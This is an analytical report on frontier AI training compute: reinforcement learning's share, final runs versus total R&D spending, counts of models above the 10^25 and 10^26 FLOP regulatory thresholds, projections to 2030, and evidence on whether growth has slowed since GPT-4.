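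### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

Few developers have said how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, and the available figures don't all measure the same thing.

| Model | Released | Size relative to pretraining | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | September 2024 | Under 10% of FLOP | Epoch AI's guess |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 20% of FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate |
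| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | About 4% of chip-hours | DeepSeek's figures |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About equal, unit unclear | xAI's description |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 10% of cost, all post-training | DeepSeek |

The two figures for R1-Zero can't both be right. In a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 101,000 hours on H800 chips. Pretraining the base model, DeepSeek-V3, had taken 2.66 million. Even at full peak speed with 16-bit numbers, 101,000 hours yield only about half the computation that Epoch AI's estimate requires:

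101,000 × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP

One-fifth of DeepSeek-V3's 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP is 6.8 × 10^23. At the 5–20% utilisation that Denain and Wu consider plausible for reinforcement learning, the run would have used between 1.8 × 10^22 and 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 0.5–2% of pretraining. DeepSeek's figures are the better evidence, and they suggest that R1-Zero's improvement took even less compute.

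Reinforcement learning's share of Grok 4's training compute depends on the unit. xAI said that it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". If that means equal FLOP, reinforcement learning made up half the total. If it means equal chip-hours, with 40% utilisation in pretraining and 10% in reinforcement learning, it made up a fifth of the FLOP. With chip-hours split equally, applying those utilisation figures to Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million H100-hours gives a total of 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, less than half of the 5 × 10^26 that Epoch AI lists.

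Epoch AI also wrote that compute for reasoning training had grown about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute had grown fourfold to fivefold a year. The reasoning rate is equivalent to at least 250x per year and could only be temporary. At that pace, a stage that starts with a tenth of pretraining's compute matches it within five months. After that, it can grow only as fast as the developer's whole training budget, unless the developer moves compute from pretraining. Language models went through a similar catch-up before 2020.

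### The final run and the rest of R&D

All these rules concern the compute behind one model. R&D compute is a much larger category that also covers scaling experiments, basic research, synthetic data and models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on it went to the final training runs of released models:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Amount |
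|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The spending totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the documents they filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared each total with the models the company released about a quarter later, because the spending comes before the release.

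MiniMax's figure is the least reliable because much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, which is too low because the spending total still includes video research. Z.ai's total is incomplete because it covers payments for outside computing services but not the company's own hardware.

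Companies behind the frontier may be able to learn from the leaders and skip some experiments, which could explain why final runs make up a higher share of R&D spending at MiniMax. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to test this explanation, but they show that final runs can be a small part of R&D spending at companies of very different sizes.

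The final runs' shares would probably be higher in FLOP than in dollars, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers fix bugs or wait for results. If OpenAI's final runs reached 40% utilisation and everything else 20%, then the 9.6% of spending that went to final runs would have bought about 17% of the operations. Heavy use of reinforcement learning in the final runs would reduce that difference.

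Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute went to safety research in the week of 13–20 July. Anthropic called this a conservative estimate because it left out work that served both safety and capability, as well as the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers.

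News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used for R&D that AI carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all R&D compute that goes to AI-driven work. Either way, the figures divide compute by purpose and can't be compared with Denain and Wu's, which separate final runs from everything else. The figures also cover only a single week, and the start or end of one large training run could change them considerably.

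### What the headline trend leaves out

Epoch AI's estimate of 5x growth per year for frontier language models covers the pretraining and post-training compute of individual released models. It leaves out synthetic data generation, teacher models, experiments and anything a company keeps for internal use. These omissions distort the growth rate only if their share of the compute behind each model changes. If that share rose from 10% to 50% over two years, measured growth of 5x per year would correspond to actual growth of 6.7x per year.

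A final training run can now be very small next to its developer's total spending. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP each, often much less. According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), McCandlish clarified that this includes post-training. Neither account states whether it also includes generating synthetic data or training a teacher model, which could easily take more compute.

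At 40% utilisation and $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s would cost about $105 million to $210 million. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Such a run would have been only 1–2% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest presumably paid for serving customers, but according to 机器之心, Kaplan also said that experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning still need enormous amounts of compute.

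Companies' total compute has not clearly grown faster than the compute used in single training runs. Spending on compute has grown an estimated 4x per year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI (You). With chip performance per dollar improving about 1.5x per year, their total compute would be growing roughly 6x and 4.5x per year, on either side of the 5x trend for individual models. However, these totals mix research with inference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes newer estimates of the computing power five large developers use for R&D and inference, including rented capacity.

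## How many models exceed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and who trains them

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Published evidence points to only four above 10^26, and one of those is doubtful. American companies developed 26 of the 33 and all four of the largest. These thresholds get attention because lawmakers have used them to decide which models need extra rules.

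### What the thresholds trigger

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

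In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to tell the federal government about the training run, their security measures and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from the last days of the Biden administration, also used 10^26 FLOP to define what *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* calls "controlled models". The Trump administration dropped that rule before companies had to comply.

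California then put the 10^26 threshold into state law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act's text, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has started training a general model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, covering basic facts such as its intended uses and restrictions, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments, including those for models they use only internally.

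New York's RAISE Act now works in nearly the same way as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The bill has the same 10^26 definition and revenue test but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and its definition of a frontier model no longer mentions distillation (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

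Federal policy has moved away from compute thresholds. An executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary review before release, and the government will identify the "covered frontier models" by their benchmark scores. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects the benchmarks to be classified.

### From GPT-4 to 33 models

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's list includes four such models released in 2023, 17 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. These counts exclude separately released fine-tuned versions of the same model.

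The true number of models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 could have been somewhat lower or much higher than the list suggests. Inflection-2 is exactly at the threshold, and eight listed models have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI also named 22 models that it thought were probably below 10^25 FLOP but might be above it. The public list still had 33 entries in late 2026, none newer than mid-2025. The current total must be considerably higher, since the list omits models such as Grok 4.

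The evidence for models above 10^26 is thinner:

| Model | Developer | Released | Estimate (FLOP) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High, from hardware, training time and company statements |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | about 2.6 × 10^26 | Moderate, with a range of 9 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative, with a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 |
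| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Moderate, scaled up from Grok 3 |

The figure for GPT-4.5 comes from the data-centre evidence. The benchmark-based estimate on Epoch AI's list would put the model below the line.

Claude Opus 4 is the model least certain to have exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimated range extends well below that threshold, and Anthropic has since said that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, even though they are more capable than Opus 4. A commenter under the backslashN post pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Claude Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold. OpenAI and Google may well have exceeded it again without saying so.

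### Why a fixed line fills up

When the largest run first passes a fixed threshold, it is usually alone. As the largest run keeps growing, the threshold drops further behind it, into the range where most developers work:

**new models above the line per year = models released per year × share of them within a factor of (largest run ÷ line) of the largest run**

Suppose that each year three models use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, nine use between a hundredth and a tenth, and 12 use between a thousandth and a hundredth. If the largest run's compute grows 5x per year, it grows tenfold every 17 months. Seventeen months after the first model exceeds a threshold, developers are releasing three models per year above it. The rate rises to 12 per year after 34 months and 24 per year after 52 months. The running total grows faster still, because it also includes the models released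 earlier.

Over the same period, the number of models trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute stays at three per year. That number changes only if developers release more models overall or train them with compute closer to the largest run's. In Epoch AI's data, the median since 2010 is also three per year, with a weak upward trend.

By Epoch AI's count, the number of models above the older threshold of 10^23 FLOP grew from two in 2017 to five by 2020 and 32 by 2022. The total was 221 in October 2024, including 94 probable cases, and 521 by November 2026.

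### Projections to 2030

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many notable models would pass various training compute thresholds by 2030. It first estimated the compute of each year's largest training run from the cluster's cost, the computing speed per dollar and the run's length. It then assumed that other models' compute, relative to the largest run, would be distributed much as it had been since 2010. From that distribution, it randomly sampled a year's worth of models and counted those above each threshold. Models built on the same pretraining run, such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1, count as one.

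The median scenario extends past trends, with compute growing 4.6x per year. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building and then stop spending more. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
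| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, above a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| First model above 10^28 FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

The scenarios differ by a factor of nine in how many models are projected to exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, but even the lowest figure is too high for that threshold to distinguish frontier models from the rest.

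Epoch AI's first projection required more electricity for training than it thought the world could supply, so it lowered the assumed cost of the largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion in the median scenario and by half in the aggressive one. The revised median scenario needs about 50 gigawatts for training in 2030, roughly half of what Epoch AI expects all AI to use by then. The aggressive scenario needs 700 gigawatts, which Epoch AI considers plausible but unlikely.

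It also tested the method on past data. Its predictions for the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of five across four high thresholds when it used data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when it used data up to 2019. These results are decent, but the test extrapolated training compute directly and skipped the step from investment to compute, where the three scenarios differ most.

The median forecast was probably too high. It put 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, but public estimates support at most four. Secrecy must explain some of the shortfall, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that it doesn't explain all of it, because a leading developer was still releasing mostly smaller models in 2026. A total of about 10 by the start of 2027, as in the conservative scenario, now looks more likely than 30, though no outsider can count them reliably.

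*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts slower growth than Epoch AI does. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 81 models above 10^26 FLOP (90% CI: 45 to 148), a number that Epoch AI's median scenario reaches about a year earlier. It also forecasts 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% CI: 103 to 306), five times the number on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list.

### Companies and countries

The next table groups Epoch AI's 33 models by developer. The last column lists each developer's largest training run among those with a numerical estimate. It includes Grok 4 and uses the higher figure for GPT-4.5.

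| Developer | Country | Models above 10^25 | Largest estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 8 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| Google | United States | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| xAI | United States | 2 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Meta | United States | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Inflection | United States | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| NVIDIA | United States | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
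| Z.ai | China | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | China | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Mistral | France | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Saudi Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

Google's figure is almost certainly out of date. Epoch AI has no estimate for Gemini 2.0 Pro or 2.5 Pro, so its largest estimate for a Google model is still the one for Gemini Ultra, from 2023. Meta's figure is a preliminary estimate for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training when Epoch AI made the list.

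The American share of models rises with the compute threshold. Epoch AI attributes just over half of models above 10^23 FLOP to the United States and a quarter to China, with 45 from the EU and 41 from the United Kingdom. Above 10^25 FLOP, the American share is 79% and the Chinese share is 12%. No Chinese or European model has a published estimate above 10^26 FLOP.

In mid-2025, the largest Chinese training runs were one and a half to two years behind the frontier in compute. The two largest on the list are Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus, whose compute Epoch AI estimated from benchmark scores, and ByteDance's Doubao-pro, whose estimate is more reliable. Grok 4 used 14 times as much compute as GLM-4-Plus and 20 times as much as Doubao-pro. At frontier growth of 5x per year, those gaps amount to 1.6 to 1.9 years. Release dates give a similar lag, since Gemini Ultra used more compute than either Chinese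 model and came out in December 2023, 19 months before Grok 4.

The lag seems to have grown since then, at least among models with published details. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25, and post-training that added about 3% would have taken the total over it. Kimi K3 may have used roughly as much compute as GPT-4, but it came out more than three years later. Alibaba and ByteDance may have trained larger models without disclosing the details.

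European developers have fallen further behind. Mistral Large 2 matched GPT-4's estimated compute in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4's release. Two years later, Mistral trained Large 4 for two months on 4,000 GPUs. At 40% utilisation, that run took about 8 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips were H100s, or 2 × 10^25 if they were the much faster B300s. In either case, Europe's best-known developer was still training at about GPT-4's scale. Counting London-based Google DeepMind as British would change this comparison, but its American parent pays for its chips.

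Developers that train later have better algorithms and can distill existing models, so a lag in FLOP doesn't imply an equal lag in ability.

### Growth within companies

Epoch AI found that the training compute of top models grew about 5x per year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and 7x per year at Meta up to May 2024. Each company has only a handful of top models, so the uncertainty intervals are wide and the differences between the three mean little. Meta did have more catching up to do, though. As late as April 2024, its largest released model, Llama 3-70B, had used about an eighth of Gemini Ultra's compute.

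A company's compute also grows in jumps, which a yearly rate doesn't show. xAI's largest run grew 15-fold from Grok-2 in August 2024 to Grok 3 six months later, after the company had built its Memphis cluster. It then grew by less than 10% over the five months from Grok 3 to Grok 4. OpenAI's largest run grew about 3.6x per year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 based on the data-centre estimate, or 1.8x based on the benchmark estimate.

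### Who has the chips

The distribution of large models by country resembles that of chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. These figures show where the chips are, which only approximately matches developers' nationalities because a foreign company can rent chips in an American data centre.

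Among companies, having more chips doesn't mean training larger models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers owned or rented in December 2025, expressed in H100s:

| Developer | Estimate | 90% CI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
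| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

xAI, the smallest of the five, has the two largest known training runs. At 40% utilisation, Anthropic's whole fleet could perform 10^26 operations in about two and a half days, so a company of this size that stays below 10^26 is choosing to do so.

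OpenAI had about 10–15% of the AI computing power operating worldwide at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). All five developers together probably had less than half. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, open-weight models and smaller developers' products. Plenty of hardware outside the leading companies could therefore train a model above 10^25 FLOP, and some could train one above 10^26.

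China's shortage is more severe, but a 10^26 FLOP training run is still possible there. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Colossus 2 must have more than the roughly 700,000 H100 equivalents at New Carlisle, the previous record holder, so Horinger has at least 50,000. If Huawei used the whole site for one run, it could reach 10^26 FLOP in two to three months at 25–40% utilisation, but nobody else could use one of the country's largest AI data centres during that time.

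### The proposal to lower the threshold

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that US rules for frontier developers start at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. The rules would cover only companies that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test for catastrophic risks and hire outside evaluators, which goes well beyond what California and New York require. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

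The main argument for a lower threshold is that developing dangerous abilities takes less compute every year. Epoch AI cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 per year. At those rates, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can match an older one trained with 10^26 after 1.4 to 3.9 years. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2024 that better algorithms and cheaper hardware together cut the cost of reaching a given ability about 1,000-fold in five years.

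Anthropic has also used its own models as evidence. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* ("Anthropic says most Claude models this year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs", 2026) reports that McCandlish said in December that a 10^26 threshold could miss highly capable models. He said that relying on it alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the rules. He thought a lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Outsiders can't check that belief, but Anthropic is asking for rules that would cover more of its own models, so its argument at least isn't self-serving in the obvious way.

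The first argument against a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is the number of models it would cover. By the median projections in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, it would cover twice as many models as a 10^26 threshold by the end of 2028, and many of them would be no more dangerous than GPT-4 was in 2023. Epoch AI concluded from its projections that regulators would need either more staff or a threshold that rises over time. Anthropic's proposal would instead lower the threshold.

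The revenue and spending tests address much of this objection because they limit how many companies are covered, however many models exceed the threshold. Z.ai had two models above 10^25 FLOP, but it spent $216 million on outside computing for R&D in the year to June 2025 and would probably have been exempt. The large developers still covered that sell in the EU already have to meet its requirements for models above 10^25 FLOP. But the tests would also exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply, which becomes easier as algorithms improve.

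There is also a political difficulty. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's rival blueprint, also from June 2026, would build federal rules on existing and pending state laws. California and New York both use a 10^26 FLOP threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did.

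From January 2027, California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Developers can tell in advance whether a model will exceed a compute threshold, since they plan its compute before a run begins, but this is hard for outsiders to verify while developers keep their totals secret. Anthropic suggests later adding a threshold based on abilities, which outsiders could check by testing a released model. However, a developer can't be sure what a model will be able to do until training is finished.

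## Whether frontier training compute has slowed since GPT-4

The compute used in the largest known training runs grew about 4x to 5x per year from GPT-4, in March 2023, to early 2025, but the record has barely risen since. Grok 4, from July 2025, is still the largest known run, and it used between 1/17 and 1/7 of the compute that those growth rates would imply for December 2026. Developers may have trained larger models without disclosing their size. They also seem to be using much of their new compute for things other than the final training run of a single model.

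### The largest runs since GPT-4

The table extends growth of 4x and 5x per year from GPT-4, rounded to 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Date | Estimate (FLOP) | At 4x per year | At 5x per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 6.5 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 2.6 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 4.7 × 10^26 |
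| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 8.4 × 10^26 |
| Largest known run (still Grok 4) | December 2026 | about 5 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 8.4 × 10^27 |

Grok 3 was on the line for 5x annual growth when it was released, and Grok 4 was on the 4x line five months later. Epoch AI has also given a lower estimate for Grok 3 of about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would place it between the two lines. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

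It is not unusual for a training compute record to stand for more than a year. Gemini Ultra held the record for 14 months, and in January 2025 its compute was five to eight times below the two trend lines. xAI closed that gap in February by releasing a model with nine times Gemini Ultra's compute, though a forecaster could reasonably have announced a slowdown a month earlier.

Grok 4 has held the record for 17 months, and the gap is wider than it was in January 2025. If no developer has completed a larger run, the record has grown only 2.4x per year since GPT-4. An undisclosed run three times as large as Grok 4's would raise that rate to 3.2x, and one seven times as large would return it to 4x.

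### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Each earlier model in the series, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5, had used more than the one before it.

The likely reason is that reinforcement learning had become a less compute-intensive way to improve a model than more pretraining. OpenAI had already made large gains with o1 without needing a better base model (the model produced by pretraining). Doing the same with a base model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more compute, because a model with five times as many active parameters needs five times as much compute to generate each practice attempt and each answer to a user.

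A rough calculation shows how GPT-5 could have used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If pretraining its base model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is fairly high for a model like GPT-4o, and reinforcement learning took the same amount, the total would be 8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is still below the low end of the estimated range for GPT-4.5 (9 × 10^25 FLOP).

The pretraining losses that OpenAI published for its base models in November 2026 fit this explanation. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 scored about as well as GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. OpenAI therefore seems to have returned to a weaker base after GPT-4.5 and relied on post-training for progress.

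### Epoch AI's estimate of continued growth

Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, still shows training compute for frontier language models growing 5x per year. This is the main evidence that the trend has continued, but it provides little information about 2026.

One problem is that the data behind the dashboard's estimate probably end in late 2025 or early 2026, even allowing for rounding. The dashboard puts the total increase since 2020 at roughly 10,000-fold, which takes 5.7 years at 5x per year. Growth at that rate from January 2020 to November 2026 would have been about 60,000-fold.

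The other problem is that a recent change barely affects a line fitted to many years of data. If compute had grown 5x per year from the start of 2020 to mid-2025 and then not at all for 17 months, a straight line fitted to models evenly spaced over the whole period would still show growth of 4.2x per year. That is inside Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x, so the headline figure is compatible with no growth since Grok 4.

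The hardware evidence for continued growth is better. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has grown 3.3x per year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The record rose from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s at a Google site to 1.5 million at SpaceX's Colossus 2. Someone could now do a much larger training run than Grok 4's, though this doesn't show that anyone has.

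### McCandlish's statement about Claude

The most direct evidence for slower growth comes from Anthropic. On 4 December 2026, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. According to IT之家, he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them much less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier of ability. backslashN reports that the 10^26 figure includes post-training. McCandlish gave no figures for individual models. He said the disclosure would hurt Anthropic competitively, but he thought the matter too important to keep secret.

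McCandlish said that compute tracks frontier progress less closely than outsiders expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. He also said that progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the algorithm research.

The largest runs may still be growing. The statement covers only "most" Claude models, so a few could be well above 10^26 FLOP, and other developers may use more compute than Anthropic does. Still, a model on the 4x line in December 2026 would need 36 times the 10^26 FLOP that most of the year's Claude models stayed below. In 2023, a developer needed a training run close to the largest in the world to have one of the best models, but Anthropic evidently no longer does.

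Outside estimates of Anthropic's compute now look too high. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN's post, had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, using 8-bit numbers. After McCandlish's statement, Nesov cut his guess to about a quarter of that. Assuming 16-bit numbers roughly halved it, and assuming the equivalent of 25,000 H100s instead of 50,000 roughly halved it again.

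Nesov also guesses that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, did exceed 10^26 FLOP. His working figure for Fable 5.0 is 3 × 10^26, which would be less training compute than Grok 4 used. These are forum guesses based on prices, hardware and assumptions about efficiency, and Anthropic has not confirmed them.

Errors of this size would matter for the trend if they applied to every developer. If all estimates for the newest models were four times too high and those for 2020 were correct, measured growth of 5x per year over five and a half years would mean a true rate of 3.9x. The effect is probably smaller, because the estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 are based on hardware rather than on the models' abilities.

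### Reinforcement learning, experiments and users

A developer's total compute can keep growing quickly while its largest run doesn't:

**growth of the final run = growth of total compute × change in the run's share**

If total compute grows 5x in a year and the final run's share of it halves, the run grows only 2.5x. If the share falls to a fifth of what it was, the run doesn't grow at all.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would use only a small share of Anthropic's training budget. Epoch AI, citing reports by The Information, puts the company's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. A run of that size on H100s costs roughly $105 million to $210 million, or 3–5% of the training budget. The rest paid for other models, experiments and unsuccessful runs.

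Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a reason why experiments would take a growing share. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's research sped up over the past year and that AI itself caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli replies that faster researchers need more compute to test their ideas, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase both together. He uses a simple model:

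**software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45**

Doubling labour alone, whether by hiring people or using AI, raises progress by 46% in this model, while doubling both labour and compute doubles it. Once Tadepalli accounts for the extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. The argument is plausible, but Tadepalli infers the growth in R&D compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it.

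AI capabilities have also improved faster while the record for training compute has not risen. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, the top score has risen 14 points per year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning.

Open-weight models give a rough idea of how much progress comes from outside pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Their scores on the same index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% CI: 35% to 75%), so about half the pace continued without any improvement in pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

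The evidence on serving users is less direct. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x. New chips have therefore improved more at running agents than their peak speeds suggest. This makes serving users cheaper and probably more attractive, but it doesn't show how developers divide their chips between serving users and training.

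### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published loss figures for the company's base models on 22 November. He wrote that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but that shared safety measures were more urgent.

The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Pachocki calls this loss log-perplexity.

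Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. The researchers fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, leaving out an unreleased internal model.

| Period | Fall in loss per year | Rise in typical probability of the right token |
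|---|---|---|
| 2022 to February 2026 | 0.022 | 2% per year |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 17% per year |

Loss has therefore fallen about seven times faster since the break. Steady growth in compute would not produce this acceleration. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about the same percentage, so steady growth should bring slightly smaller absolute improvements each year.

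### Explanations for the faster fall

The **delayed scaling** explanation is that OpenAI failed to increase pretraining for about two years and then caught up. LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that this should be the default explanation. Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and Spud appeared close to the break in METR's chart. OpenAI had also accumulated far more chips than it was using for pretraining. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. A very large run usually takes three or four months, so there was time for at least one further increase in scale.

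GPT-4.5 supports this account. In February 2025, OpenAI reached about the same loss as GPT-5.5 by training a larger model, then returned to weaker base models. Some of the improvement in 2026 only recovered that earlier performance, so the acceleration looks more sudden than it was. gw doesn't claim to be certain of the account, which rests partly on "common knowledge" in the industry rather than published figures.

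*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured how much public training methods improved from 2019 to 2025 by training small models with every combination of each year's best-known design and public data. Better data had the same effect as 12 times more compute, and better model designs had the same effect as 3.7 times more. Together, these improvements were equivalent to multiplying compute by about 1.9 each year.

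Steady progress at this rate wouldn't explain a sudden break, but a large improvement that OpenAI adopted all at once could. Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods in 2026 had the same effect as about tripling compute. The small scale of Patel and Han's experiments is a serious limitation, since their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's total. They measured benchmark scores because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different data.

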